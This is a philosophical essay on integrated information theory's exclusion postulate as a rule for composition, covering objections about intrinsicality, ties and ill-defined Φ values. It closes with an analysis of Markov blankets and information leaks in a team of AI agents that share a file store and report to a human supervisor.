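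*Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025) argues that there are "no free lunches in mereology", because every view of parts and wholes contradicts common sense somewhere. That is true, but some views contradict it more often than others. Under van Inwagen's restriction, dogs exist but tables don't, while under the maximal integration rule neither seems to exist, apart from some region of the dog's brain.

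Tononi and colleagues classify tables and bodies as extrinsic entities, which exist only relative to a conscious observer. These are sets with more integrated information than most competing sets, but not the most. A body, for instance, should have more integrated information than the body plus a hat, or than a pair of ears plus some shoes.

A defender of the rule could add a third clause to include such sets, but "most" comes in degrees, so borderline cases would return. If relative existence is real existence, Sider's argument against vague existence applies to tables again. If relative existence is only a way of describing how observers group things, the vagueness is harmless, but tables and bodies still do not exist in the sense the composition question is about.

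### Wholes that come and go

A set's integrated information depends on its current state, so whether it counts as a system can change while its parts and wiring stay the same. McQueen and Tsuchiya accept that an object ceases to exist if its Φ falls below that of an overlapping set. If the Φ values of the two pairs and their union hovered around 1.00, the number of systems could switch repeatedly between two and one.

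Tononi and Boly suggest that a state of the brain region behind our experience might last about 30 milliseconds. If the region's border could change with every state, it could change about 33 times a second. The same object might still persist through these changes, since ordinary things survive the loss of parts, as a cell survives the replacement of its membrane. Tononi and Boly describe what exists as a structure that is constantly renewed. But the rule determines only what exists at a moment, so its defenders must also explain when an earlier whole and a later one are the same object.

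Dreamless sleep is a harder case. Tononi and Boly hold that a sleeper who stops dreaming ceases to exist as a conscious entity. Her organs are intact, but a small chemical change in the brain has broken the main complex into many tiny ones. This is close to common sense as a claim about consciousness, but as a claim about composition it means that a large object in her head disappears several times a night and returns when she dreams or wakes. Van Inwagen's organisms continue to exist during sleep because they stay alive.

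Some things may stop existing and later exist again. For example, many people would say that a watch is the same watch after a repairer takes it apart and puts it back together. But if the watch stops existing in between, that is because its parts were separated, whereas the sleeper's neurons stay in place and remain connected.

### A world without gaps

Barrett and colleagues argue that integrated information theory implies a "tiling of space and time with substrates of consciousness". On their reading, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one substrate at any moment, and the borders between substrates shift as matter moves and interacts. Most of these substrates would have almost no experience. They do not consider this form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere, a problem for the theory, and they suggest the term "proto-consciousness" for the simplest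 cases.

Exclusion implies only that the tiles do not overlap. To rule out gaps, we also need every piece of matter to belong to some set with positive integrated information. But a unit that no loop passes through has a score of zero, and no complex can include it. Perhaps no such units exist in nature. A particle that persists helps to determine its own next state, as the self-linked unit did in the universe of eight, so it could be a tiny complex by itself.

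Whether there are gaps also depends on the definition of a complex. Suppose A and B together have a Φ of 0.6, B and C together have 0.5, C alone has 0.1, and every other set has less than 0.5. The repeated search that divides a universe into complexes first picks out AB and removes it. C is then the only unit left, so it becomes a complex. Under McQueen and Tsuchiya's definition, however, a complex must have more Φ than any overlapping candidate. C has less than BC, so it is not a complex, even though BC isn't one either.

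On McQueen and Tsuchiya's rule, C then fails both clauses and composes nothing. But by their definitions everything is a part of itself, so C composes C. Van Inwagen avoids this problem by adding that a single thing always composes something, and McQueen and Tsuchiya could do the same. Switching to the repeated search would solve the problem for C, but not for a unit with a score of zero.

The tiling is compatible with the claim that tables do not exist. All the matter in a table belongs to some whole, but the table itself need not be one of those wholes, just as tiles can cover a floor without any tile having the shape of the room. In the universe of eight units, three complexes cover everything, while a universalist counts 255 objects.

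The tiling even helps in denying that tables exist. The paraphrase needs things arranged in the shape of a table, and if there are no gaps, tiny complexes throughout the tabletop can be those things. The rule therefore differs from nihilism, which allows only simples.

However, the borders of the tiles don't have to follow the edges that we see. If a molecule in the tabletop interacted more closely with a molecule in a plate than either did with its other neighbours, the two might form a complex. That complex would exist as an object, although the table and the plate would not. This is harder to accept than the absence of tables, because the paraphrase explains why we talk about objects that do not exist, but gives us no reason to believe in an object that straddles the table and the plate.

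## Objections to the exclusion postulate

The exclusion postulate would allow an object to include parts of both a table and a plate. Critics object that nothing in experience supports it, that it makes a system's consciousness depend on its surroundings, that it works poorly when candidate systems have equal integration scores, and that these scores have no definite values for real systems such as brains.

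### What definite experience supports

The postulate rests on the claim that every experience is definite. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, accepts that we have one experience at a time but argues that the theory infers too much from this fact. A person may be sure that she isn't having two experiences at once, but she can't infer from this whether a larger or smaller system that shares her neurons is having one too. Cerullo adds that the postulate seems untestable, since nobody could find out that she was part of another conscious entity.

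The philosopher Tim Bayne objects instead that the exclusion axiom is hardly self-evident. He reads it as the claim that consciousness is never vague, which philosophers such as David Papineau and Michael Tye reject. He debated this with Hedda Hassel Mørch and Colin Klein in *Symposium on Bayne*, an online discussion of his 2018 paper on the theory's axioms. Mørch replies that an axiom only has to be evident to someone who examines her own experience, and that most people who reject the axioms do so for other reasons, such as wanting to fit consciousness into physical science. She also thinks that experiments can support an axiom indirectly, if the matching postulate makes correct predictions about people who can report what they experience.

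Bayne objects that introspection shows what your own experience is like, and perhaps what all human experience must be like, but he doesn't see how it could show what an octopus's experience must be like. This is a serious problem for a theory that applies its axioms to everything from brains to pairs of molecules. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *Counting Subjects* that the number of conscious subjects can be indeterminate, for instance between none and one, or between one and two. If they are right, a theory that always gives a whole number is wrong about such cases. Even Barrett and colleagues, who defend much of the theory, say exclusion is arguably the only axiom that introspection does not make obvious, though they think it a reasonable assumption.

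Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, locates the gap more precisely. The theory applies exclusion to whole systems and also inside each system, where a group of units may contribute to experience through only one cause and one effect. Moon examines the second use and separates two claims:

- Only one cause and one effect can count.
- They must be the most irreducible ones.

Tononi and his colleagues support the first claim by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more things than we need. But Moon points out that we might need at least two causes. The theory's idea that a thing exists to the degree that it is irreducible supports the second claim.

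Moon then tries to close the gap himself. Suppose a group of neurons contributed to Mary's vision through two cause-effect pairs, one producing red and the other blue. If both pairs contributed to the same experience, red and blue would overlap at one place in her visual field. If they contributed to two experiences, those experiences would share a physical basis, and Moon expects them to blend, as when someone hears colours. He concludes that a group can contribute through only one such pair.

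The second half of this argument assumes what is in dispute. When someone hears colours, the blending happens inside one person's experience. But two overlapping sets of neurons could support two separate experiences with no shared content, each with its own exact borders, and neither subject would notice the other.

*Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (Blackmon, 2021) quotes a 2015 passage in which Tononi makes the appeal to parsimony for whole systems. Tononi thinks it simpler to posit one cause–effect structure than many overlapping ones that "would make no further difference". Blackmon replies that exclusion reduces the number of conscious things but adds complexity elsewhere, because it implies that two physically identical things can differ in whether they are conscious. Tononi's phrase is also hard to reconcile with his own theory, because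 if experience exists for itself, a second subject would make a difference to itself even if nothing else changed.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* relies more on the principle of maximal existence, which says that what exists is what exists the most, than on parsimony. It uses the principle to select a system's cause and effect, its units and its grain. The principle would be more credible if it helped to explain something we can observe, and Mørch argues in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* that it might. People lose consciousness in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, although their brains still have some integrated information. With exclusion, this is simple to explain. The large region that normally supports consciousness now has less integrated information than smaller groups of neurons inside it, so it is not conscious. Without exclusion, the large region would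 still be dimly conscious, and we would have to explain why nobody remembers it.

This seems to me the best argument for the postulate, and it doesn't depend on introspection. But Mørch acknowledges that nobody knows whether the large region's score falls below the others. McQueen and Tsuchiya also can't use the argument, because they want a rule for composition that takes no position on consciousness.

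### A conscious system and its unconscious duplicate

Blackmon mainly objects that exclusion makes consciousness depend on a system's surroundings. He holds that a property is intrinsic only if every physical duplicate of a thing with that property also has it. Your blood type and body temperature pass this test, but your location and access to Wi-Fi do not.

Suppose T is a region of a brain that scores higher on integration than every set that overlaps it, and S is a part of T. According to the exclusion postulate, T is conscious and S is not. Now suppose someone builds S*, an exact duplicate of S, and attaches simple devices that play it a fixed track of the signals that S receives from the rest of T, with the same timing. The devices receive nothing back from S*, so any set that joins them to S* scores zero. If no part of S* outscores the whole, S* is conscious. S and S* have the same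 structure, receive the same signals and do the same things, yet the postulate implies that only S* is conscious.

Blackmon compares having the highest score to being the most attractive person at a party, which someone can stop being when another guest walks in. He draws several consequences from the case:

- Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that is physically identical to a conscious one but has no experience. They usually discuss zombies as something we can conceive of, but S would be a real one.
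- Malicious neuroscientists could turn you into a zombie by building the conscious region of your brain into a more integrated whole, while making sure that the region went on working exactly as it would have done.
- If you know that you are conscious, you can infer that nothing in the universe that contains your conscious region has a higher score. That is a lot to learn about the universe by examining your own mind.

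Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, argues that almost every theory of consciousness faces a version of this problem, because these three claims are inconsistent:

1. Consciousness is intrinsic.
2. Conscious systems do not overlap with other conscious systems.
3. More fundamental properties, such as the physical properties of neurons, constitute consciousness.

If the brain region that supports your experience lost one neuron, the remaining region would presumably still be conscious, since losing one neuron doesn't make anyone unconscious. If that smaller region's own physical properties are enough for consciousness, it must also be conscious now, while it is still inside the larger region. Then two overlapping systems are conscious, which the exclusion postulate rules out. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, points out that the same problem arises for global workspace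 theory, which links consciousness to a hub that broadcasts information across the brain, because the hub would still be a workspace without one of its neurons.

One response is to reject the first claim and accept that a system's consciousness depends partly on its surroundings. Barrett and colleagues favour a milder version of this response, in which "intrinsic" means only that an experience exists independently of any outside observer's point of view. Matter outside the system can then help determine whether it is conscious. This removes the contradiction between the theory's axioms, but S and S* still differ in the way that Blackmon finds incredible.

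Blackmon's own solution is to reject the second claim and allow overlap, so that S and S* are both conscious. However, according to Mørch, anything with a nonzero score would then have its own experience, including smaller and larger segments of the brain, social groups and the solar system.

Mørch's later paper collects arguments against allowing overlap. Merricks argued that if persons overlap, every haircut is murder, because it destroys persons who are partly made of the hair. Jonathan Simon argued that if overlap were allowed, people with more neurons would contain more minds and so have a higher moral status. Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo reply that perhaps only experiences matter morally, not the number of subjects who share them. Some philosophers, however, think that overlap already occurs in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins joined at the brain. Tatiana can see through both of Krista's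 eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's.

Allowing overlap would not make consciousness fully intrinsic, because, as Mørch notes, integrated information itself depends on the surroundings. Suppose, for example, that unit A always copies B, while B copies A when an outside switch is on and turns off when the switch is off. Both units are now off. If the switch is on, they form a pair that swaps states, and their φs is 2 ibits. If the switch is off, A has no influence on B, and their φs is zero. Nothing about A and B differs between the two cases, and both units stay off in each.

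The third way out is to deny that physical properties constitute consciousness, and Mørch suggests that this may be the best option for integrated information theory. An intrinsic property can have causes outside the thing that has it, so the highest score could cause consciousness without being identical to it. But if consciousness is separate from the physical world, it is hard to see how it could affect behavior, since physical events seem to have sufficient physical causes. Mørch therefore looks to Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only how things relate to one another and that consciousness, or something close to it, is what they are like in themselves. Blackmon replies that none of this helps with his case, because S* is conscious and its duplicate S is not, whether the highest score constitutes consciousness or merely causes it.

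Composition's dependence on surroundings is less strange than it first appears. The bricks of a house, excluding its chimney, do not make up a second house, but they would make up a house if someone removed the chimney. However, a universalist can say that those bricks composed something all along and that only its classification changes. Under an exclusion rule without McQueen and Tsuchiya's part clause, removing the chimney could create a new object without changing the remaining bricks. The part clause softens this result by letting a system S exist as a part of a larger system T if S has causes and effects of its own within T.

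Tononi's own version is harder to defend on this point. He denies that excluded sets exist, so whether a complex exists depends on the scores of sets that don't exist. He could reply that the scores describe how the units respond to interventions, but he and his colleagues also deny that the neurons exist alongside the conscious person they support.

### Groups that end their members' consciousness

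People could end up in the same position as S. Blackmon credits Terence Horgan with observing that, under integrated information theory, conscious humans would all become zombies if they interacted so closely that their group had more integrated information than any one of them. The people in Horgan's case behave differently once they form the group, whereas S and S* behave identically.

Mørch gives a version in which brains are connected in a grid. The integrated information of a suitable grid grows in proportion to its number of elements. Ten brains would have far less integrated information together than each has alone, but if we kept adding brains, the grid would eventually have more than any single brain, perhaps at the trillionth. Under the exclusion postulate, every brain in the grid would then instantly stop being conscious, including distant brains that the last one added had not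 yet affected.

Tononi told Mørch that if the connections contain any noise, adding more elements eventually stops increasing the total integrated information. Real connections always contain some noise, so a grid of brains may never have more integrated information than a single brain. Mørch answers that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that real grids could exceed simpler conscious elements. Tononi's reply therefore offers some reassurance that grids will not overtake our own brains, but it does not resolve the objection in principle.

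Eric Schwitzgebel makes the same point with a much smaller addition. As Cerullo reports the argument, the theory implies that a person would immediately lose consciousness if a tiny organism became part of her brain, because the larger system would take priority. This is overstated, because a larger system takes priority only if it scores higher. But if the brain with the organism did score higher than the brain without it, even by a tiny margin, the original system would stop being conscious and the slightly larger one would replace it. Whether that counts as the person losing consciousness depends on what makes someone the same subject over time, which the score does not determine.

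Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, argues that the ban on overlap replaces one set of counterintuitive results with another. The ban also conflicts with a principle many materialists share, that beings that are broadly similar in behaviour, self-reports, functional sophistication and evolutionary history shouldn't differ radically in whether they are conscious. Defenders of the theory already reject that principle, because they think two systems can behave identically even if only one has the feedback that consciousness requires. The objection should therefore matter more to people still deciding whether to accept the theory than to those who already do.

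Mørch describes a change to the postulate that would protect the members of a group. Her modified version has two clauses:

- Conscious systems never overlap at the same grain.
- A grain has conscious systems only if integrated information is higher there than at every finer grain.

Without the exclusion postulate, a galaxy considered as a system of stars, or the internet considered as a system of computers, could become conscious without ending anyone else's consciousness. A conscious brain would also no longer prevent the particles it contains from being conscious.

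Mørch proposed this modified rule to reconcile integrated information theory with Russellian panpsychism, a form of Russellian monism in which everything physical has, or belongs to something that has, some experience. One drawback she sees is that a patch of green that looks perfectly uniform to you might consist of the blue and yellow experiences of particles in your brain, so your experience would be both uniform and complex. Anyone who uses the rule only for composition can ignore this drawback, because it concerns experience. The rule would let particles, brains and perhaps larger groups exist together while still allowing only one boundary among rivals at each grain. But it doesn't help S, because S and T consist of units of the same grain.

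### When candidates tie

Symmetry can force two integrated information scores to be exactly equal, which would almost never happen if the scores were random real numbers. Suppose three units, A, B and C, are all on. A and C each copy B, while B turns on only if A and C were both on. Swapping A and C changes nothing, so the pairs AB and BC must have the same score.

AB, BC and ABC tie with a φs of 2 ibits, and all other sets score zero. With C held on, A and B copy each other, so AB is the familiar pair that swaps states. For ABC, several divisions tie as the weakest, each losing half an ibit per possible connection cut. The theory breaks this tie by choosing the division with the largest total loss, which is 2 ibits.

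Blackmon notes that the exclusion postulate, as Oizumi and colleagues stated it in 2014, does not cover ties between overlapping sets. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* adds a rule for them. If several sets tie for the highest score and all overlap, they are excluded, and the next best set that has no equal is selected. In the three-unit example, the tied sets AB, BC and ABC all contain B, so all three are excluded. No other set has a positive score, so the universe contains no complex, although its units are as tightly linked as those of the isolated pair.

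The rule that tied overlapping sets drop out can make a lower-scoring set the complex. Suppose AB and BC both score 0.5, ABC scores 0.3 and every other set scores less. AB and BC drop out, so ABC becomes the complex. If AB's score then rose by a billionth, AB would be the complex instead.

IIT 4.0 justifies its other tie-breaking rules with the principle of maximal existence. If two possible effects of a system tie, for example, the system has the more irreducible one. For tied systems it gives no such justification and refers the reader to other papers for details. Part of the provision follows from the theory: a system has to be definite, and picking AB over BC would be arbitrary, so neither can win. But this doesn't explain why ABC should win instead. AB and BC both overlap ABC and have higher scores, so by the principle of maximal existence they should exclude it. The rule that ABC wins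 therefore looks like a stipulation, and one that conflicts with the principle that supports the rest of the postulate.

Ties also occur inside a system, where they affect the experience instead of the boundary. Within a complex, the theory identifies a basic quality of experience, or quale, with the most irreducible cause and effect of a group of units. Moon explains that a group can have several causes and effects that tie for most irreducible, so the theory leaves open which quale the group contributes. Stephan Krohn and Dirk Ostwald, who first discussed this systematically, called it "quale underdetermination". This problem threatens the claim that the theory determines what each experience is like. It matters less for McQueen and Tsuchiya's rule, which depends only on whether a part has an irreducible cause and effect, not on which one.

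### Scores without definite values

The exclusion postulate requires comparing values of integrated information, but Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued in 2019 that these values are not well defined for most physical systems. Barrett and colleagues repeated the argument in 2026. Calculating the values requires the probability of each possible next state given the present state alone. This probability has a single value only if the system has no memory, meaning that once we know its present state, knowing its past does not help us predict its future. Many descriptions of real systems do not meet this condition.

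For example, suppose a lamp stays on for two seconds, then off for two seconds, and so on. We describe it once a second as on or off. If it is on now, whether it will be on in a second depends on whether it was on a second ago. There are several ways to get the single probability that the formula needs:

| Assumption about the lamp | Next state | φs (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| It has just changed | the same as now | 1 |
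| It is about to change | the opposite | 1 |
| Both are equally likely | on or off, with equal probability | 0 |

We could instead describe the lamp with four states, one for each second of its cycle, which avoids the memory problem. But exclusion requires a search over all grains, so the theory also needs a score for the two-state description. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the calculation has no definite result whenever even one grain has memory. This is the case for a brain, because brain activity has memory at the grains scientists typically use to model it.

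A defender could add a rule for filling in the missing past. Barrett and Mediano considered treating every possible history as equally likely, but the result doesn't always settle on a value as the history gets longer. It doesn't settle for a random walk, for example, which moves by random steps and has no typical position to return to. Another rule derives every coarse description from the finest one, treating all the fine states as equally likely. This gives zero for the lamp, but it requires a finest level with no memory and a finite number of states. Physics may have no such level, since its most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields that change in continuous time.

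Continuous quantities also cause trouble at larger scales. The theory gives every possible state equal weight, but a neuron's membrane voltage has no exact upper or lower limit, and no probability distribution can give equal weight to every number on an unlimited range. The theory therefore has to divide the range into a finite number of states, and Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the scores stay bounded as the divisions become finer. The scores grow without limit in the simplest case, a unit that always keeps its state. With n states, it scores log₂ n ibits, which is 1 for two states and 8 for 256. In real systems, noise would probably stop this growth by blurring neighbouring states together.

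McQueen and Tsuchiya answer that researchers are still extending the theory to more kinds of system, which is a reasonable but limited reply. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether a revised theory could be both well defined and compatible with fundamental physics. But until someone produces one, the theory defines an exact boundary only for toy networks.

### Proxies and approximations

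Some scientists describe their measurements as approximations of a brain's integrated information (Φ), but Barrett and colleagues think they should call them proxies. To approximate a quantity, we need it to have a definite value, and we need a limit on how far off the estimate could be. Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path because physicists can work out how much its prediction differs from that of Einstein's theory. A country's gross domestic product is only a proxy for its standard of living because no formula connects the two. Φ has no definite value for a brain, so no measurement can approximate it.

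The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse to someone's brain and record the response with electrodes on the scalp. The response spreads widely and differs between electrodes in conscious people, but stays close to the site of the pulse and is more uniform in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The index measures how varied the response is, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

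Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have developed the index without integrated information theory. But they argue that proxies of this kind capture at most two of the theory's six axioms, and that the results fit weaker versions of the theory, and arguably global workspace theory, just as well. The index gives one number for a brain's response and doesn't compare the brain with the brain minus a neuron, or with the brain plus the rest of the body. Even a perfect match between the index and consciousness would therefore not test the exclusion postulate.

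### What the rule can settle without exact values

Some of the theory's conclusions do not require a precise score. A set of units scores zero unless feedback connects them all, and we can check that from the wiring alone. A woman watching a recorded film does not form a system with it, because nothing she does affects the film, but this test does not rule out a system that contains her and a friend on a video call.

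The wiring also determines much of the structure inside some simple networks. As Barrett and colleagues point out, researchers have used grids to explain why visual experience seems spread out in space, and one-way chains to explain why time seems to flow, without calculating Φ. They only needed to know which groups of units would lose information if cut in two.

The exclusion postulate is meant as a rule for choosing between systems that contain feedback loops, such as a student's brain, her body and her class. Applying it requires comparing their values of integrated information. If those values are not defined, the claim that the brain has the highest is an informed guess.

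Even the test for loops is less useful outside toy networks. Gravity links the woman and the film projector very slightly in both directions, so someone has to decide which influences are too weak to count, just as they do with Markov blankets.

Klein suggests a more modest use for the theory. Its axioms could work like Euclid's, which define a kind of space without guaranteeing that any real thing matches it exactly. A stick of dry spaghetti isn't a Euclidean line, but it is close enough for geometry to be useful. Similarly, a brain might resemble one of the theory's complexes closely enough for us to learn from the comparison. But resemblance comes in degrees, so this use gives up the sharp boundary.

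## Markov blankets applied to a team of AI agents

A team of AI agents is in one way an easier case for Markov blankets than a cell or a brain, because software agents affect one another through channels that somebody built and can log. Take the test case again, in which a coordinator and four workers share a file store, and a human supervisor reads the store and can message the coordinator. Suppose the agents can also call outside tools, such as a web search. There are four natural places to draw a boundary:

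| Inside | Blanket | What the blanket separates |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Everything it reads and writes | Its private reasoning from everything else |
| One worker, as seen from the others | The contents of the store | One worker's reasoning from another's |
| The five agents | The supervisor's messages, tool calls and their results, and the files the supervisor reads | The team from the supervisor and the rest of the world |
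| The five agents, the store and the supervisor | Tool calls and their results, and whatever the supervisor sees, hears, says and does elsewhere | The team and its supervisor from the rest of the world |

A single agent has an unusually sharp boundary. A language model computes probabilities for the next word from the text in its context window and its weights, the numbers set during training, and then draws a word at random according to those probabilities. Leaving the weights aside for now, if different agents' draws are independent, any information an agent shares with the rest of the world came in through what it read or went out through what it wrote.

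The store is a less reliable boundary. Suppose two workers each toss a coin in private and, at the same moment, add 1 to a total in the store if it lands heads. If the total is 1, learning one worker's toss reveals the other's. The total is 1 half the time, so given the store's contents, the tosses share half a bit of information on average, although they were independent. This is the sprinkler effect from Pearl's pavement example. The dependence disappears if the store also logs who added what.

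The team's boundary has a different problem. The agents exchange drafts through the store, so the store seems to belong inside the boundary. But internal states cannot directly influence external ones, and the supervisor, who is outside the team, reads the store directly. Every file she reads is therefore part of the blanket. If we count her as part of the team, the store can move inside, but then her phone calls to friends become part of the blanket.

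All four boundaries pass a test of independence over whole histories, provided the log records each agent's reading and writing separately, but so does the boundary around every other group. The five agents, the store and the supervisor form 127 groups, and each of them, even one worker plus the supervisor, has a blanket made of its members' inputs and outputs. These are the same 127 objects that a mereological universalist would count.

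### The overwritten file

Requiring independence at each instant would shorten the list, but for a poor reason. Suppose a file in the store contains a random bit X, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Workers 1 and 2 each copy it into their private notes, W₁ and W₂. The coordinator then overwrites the file with a new random bit Y, independent of X.

Given the store's present content, each worker's notes are still completely uncertain, and reading one worker's notes removes all the uncertainty about the other's:

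I(W₁; W₂ | Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Given the store's history, there is no uncertainty left to remove:

I(W₁; W₂ | X, Y) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits

So, as in the earlier coin example, the store's history is a blanket between the workers, but its present state is not. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which compares the free energy principle with integrated information theory, accordingly treats internal and external states as independent given the blanket's whole path.

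In practice, the bit might be a coding rule that the coordinator later revised. Two workers who read the old rule will keep making the same mistake, and someone who looks only at the current files won't see why.

If the file store kept old versions of each file, as many do, X would still be part of its present content, and the workers would share no information given that content. Deleting the old versions would destroy the instantaneous blanket even if no agent ever read them. Whether the workers have a boundary between them would then depend on a storage setting that doesn't affect what they do.

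### Shared weights

The five agents have the same weights, which a modeller can treat either as a fixed background or as a variable that influences all five. Suppose training gave the model a preference for one of two ways of naming files, and a modeller new to the model thinks either preference equally likely. Each copy follows the preference 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two workers have each privately chosen a name but not yet written anything.

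If we treat the weights as a variable, the two workers' choices agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so one choice carries about 0.32 bits of information about the other. If we treat the same workers' weights as fixed and known, the choices share no information, because the only remaining variation is each worker's independent 10% chance of departing from the preference.

There is some reason to treat the weights as fixed, because probabilities in Friston's steady state describe how much time a system spends in each state, and the weights don't change while the team is working. But if a developer replaces the model every month, each replacement changes the weights of all five agents at once, and a study of the team over several years ought to include the weights as a variable. Since they influence every agent directly, they would then belong to every agent's blanket.

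One could also put the weights inside the boundary. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) discusses functional decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's proposal for how agents should choose. An agent that reasons this way draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function. A copy of the model that is helping a stranger with a tax return might then belong to the same system as the coordinator. Critch thinks this only moves the problem from physical space to a space of possible algorithms, where someone still has to say which parts are inputs, outputs and insides.

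Shared training influences the agents, however one models it. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a paper on using language models in social science, warns that groups of agents may agree too early because they share biases from training. In the simulations in *A Variational Approach to Scripts*, the parts of a system organised themselves into a target pattern, provided they all had the same model with the same parameters. But the blanket test doesn't determine whether the modeller should count the influence of shared training as part of the boundary or hold it constant.

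### Group blankets in simulated agents

Several researchers have studied groups of artificial agents as single agents, though few have looked for the group's blanket. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, simulated a group that played a three-armed bandit, a gambling machine with three levers. One lever gave the better outcome 80% of the time and the other two gave it 20% of the time. The group had three kinds of member:

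- A sensory agent copied each outcome and passed it on.
- Between 4 and 100 internal agents each chose a lever, using a standard model from active inference, the theory of behaviour built on the free energy principle.
- An active agent counted their choices as votes and pulled a lever for the group.

Waade and colleagues recorded only what the group as a whole observed and did, and fitted the same kind of model to this record as if it came from one agent. They estimated the group's action precision, which is low for an agent that chooses almost at random and high for one that nearly always takes the option it thinks best. In a preliminary check, they could recover known values accurately when these were 1 or lower, but not when they were higher.

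| What they varied | The group's precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing: identical members, and the group followed each vote with a probability equal to its share | The same as each member's |
| Members differed in precision | Rose with the members' average, but more slowly |
| The group always took the option with the most votes | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Members preferred different outcomes | Much lower |

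The third result has a simple explanation. If each member independently votes for the best lever half the time and for each of the others a quarter of the time, a group that picks levers in proportion to its votes will pick the best one half the time, whatever its size. A group that picks the lever with the most votes, breaking ties at random, will pick the best one about 59% of the time with four members and more than 99% of the time with a hundred.

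The fourth result shows the limits of using the method to decide what counts as one system. From outside its blanket, a group whose members want different things looks like one indecisive agent. Waade and colleagues accept that different models can produce the same behaviour, and that an emergent group need not have a suitable model of its surroundings.

Waade and colleagues gave the group its Markov blanket by placing the agents by hand in a structure they call "predefined". They did not examine how agents might come to be arranged this way. They say their method also applies to blankets that emerge, provided someone can identify the group's sensory and active states.

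Identifying a group's Markov blanket can be difficult. In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023), Conor Heins and his co-authors simulated moving particles that coordinate because each expects to keep a certain distance from its neighbours. Waade and colleagues suggest that the centre of such a group might serve as its active state, but doubt that the centre would count as part of a blanket in the usual sense.

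*Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022), by Heins, Brennan Klein and others, proves that a collective of specially designed agents behaves like a spin glass, a physicist's model of many interacting magnets. The collective can then be described as carrying out a kind of inference that no member carries out. But the match is "very fragile", and simple changes to the agents or to how they interact break it. If a team of AI agents counted as one agent only because of such a match, a slight change to one member's instructions could end that status.

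In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins (2026) simulated schools of 4 to 256 fish. The fish attract one another, align their directions and swim more slowly in darker water, but none of them can tell which way the darkness lies. Because fish on the darker side slow down, differences in speed across the school indicate the direction. Heins used a model to estimate the direction from these differences, then compared the estimate with the true direction. A score of 1 means the two match, and 0 means they are at right angles.

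The score for the whole school fell from 0.97 with 64 fish to 0.54 with 256, because the direction of the darkness differs across a large school. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, the estimates' accuracy dropped to nearly zero, which is good evidence that the information lies in how speeds are arranged across the school. The model also became overconfident as schools grew. With 128 fish, its squared errors were about three times the predicted size.

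These results describe what a school could be estimating, assuming that the fish form a school. Heins did not test whether anything screens the fish off from the water, and the simulation fixed which fish took part. He acknowledges that his division of the school into overlapping patches was a modelling choice. Accuracy also declines as the school grows, but the decline does not indicate a size at which one school becomes two.

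A more general account appears in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), which gives three conditions under which several agents, each with its own blanket, can be described as one larger agent:

1. The agents affect one another only through their blankets and the surroundings they share.
2. Each agent's own processing is faster than the exchange between agents.
3. The whole collection settles into a steady state.

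The collective blanket then consists of the inputs and outputs that face the rest of the world, and everything that passes between the agents counts as internal. The five agents meet the first condition if the store is their only link. They may not meet the third, because a team that finishes a project and disbands has no steady state. However, Waade and colleagues note that versions of the theory based on whole histories don't need one.

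The second condition makes it awkward to define a team by these conditions. Agents that use the store every second may exchange information as fast as they think, and so fail the condition. Agents that use it once a year meet the condition easily, and it does not exclude agents that never use the store. The conditions describe when a simpler description is available, and that description remains available even as the agents stop being a team.

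Studies of real language models have used other measures. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures synergy, roughly the information in a group's behaviour that no single member's behaviour contains. It finds that prompting agents to consider one another's thinking moves a group from disorder towards stable, shared goals. But *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) argues that existing work either measures emergence without a criterion for when a collective agent exists, or applies only to particular domains.

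Beck and Ramstead designed an algorithm to look for moving blankets. Researchers could in principle run it on a team's logs to identify the group's blanket instead of assuming one. The result would apply to the team in only one environment, because Beck and Ramstead define a type of object by how its blanket behaves over time and accept that this makes the definition specific to an environment. The same five agents might therefore count as one type of object when they write software and another when they plan a conference.

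### Measuring the leak

Critch offers a graded alternative to a blanket that must be exact. He describes the whole world as a series of states, each of which depends only on the one before, and divides each state into four parts. The inside V, which he calls the viscera, is separated from the environment E by an active boundary A, which the inside mainly controls, and a passive boundary P, which the environment mainly controls. He then defines two leaks:

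Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

A prime marks the next step, I is conditional mutual information, and Agg combines the values over time, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is how much information the environment gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state, including its inputs, already gives. Exfiltration is the same in the other direction. The boundary is perfect if both are zero.

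Critch's measure handles the overwritten file well. When worker 1 copies X, the bit arrives through its inputs, which belong to P. Afterwards the bit is part of V, which we already hold fixed. Neither step counts as a leak, although the two workers share a bit. The measure captures only what crosses the boundary outside the proper channels, and two agents can have a common past without any such crossing.

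A boundary drawn around the five agents and their store leaks if the supervisor changes a file directly instead of messaging the coordinator. If there is a 1% chance of this in any minute, and nothing inside the team predicts when she will do it, the infiltration is about 0.08 bits a minute. If she works only one hour in every 24, the average falls to about 0.003 bits a minute, while the maximum is still 0.08. Anyone setting a tolerance for the leak must first choose between the average and the maximum.

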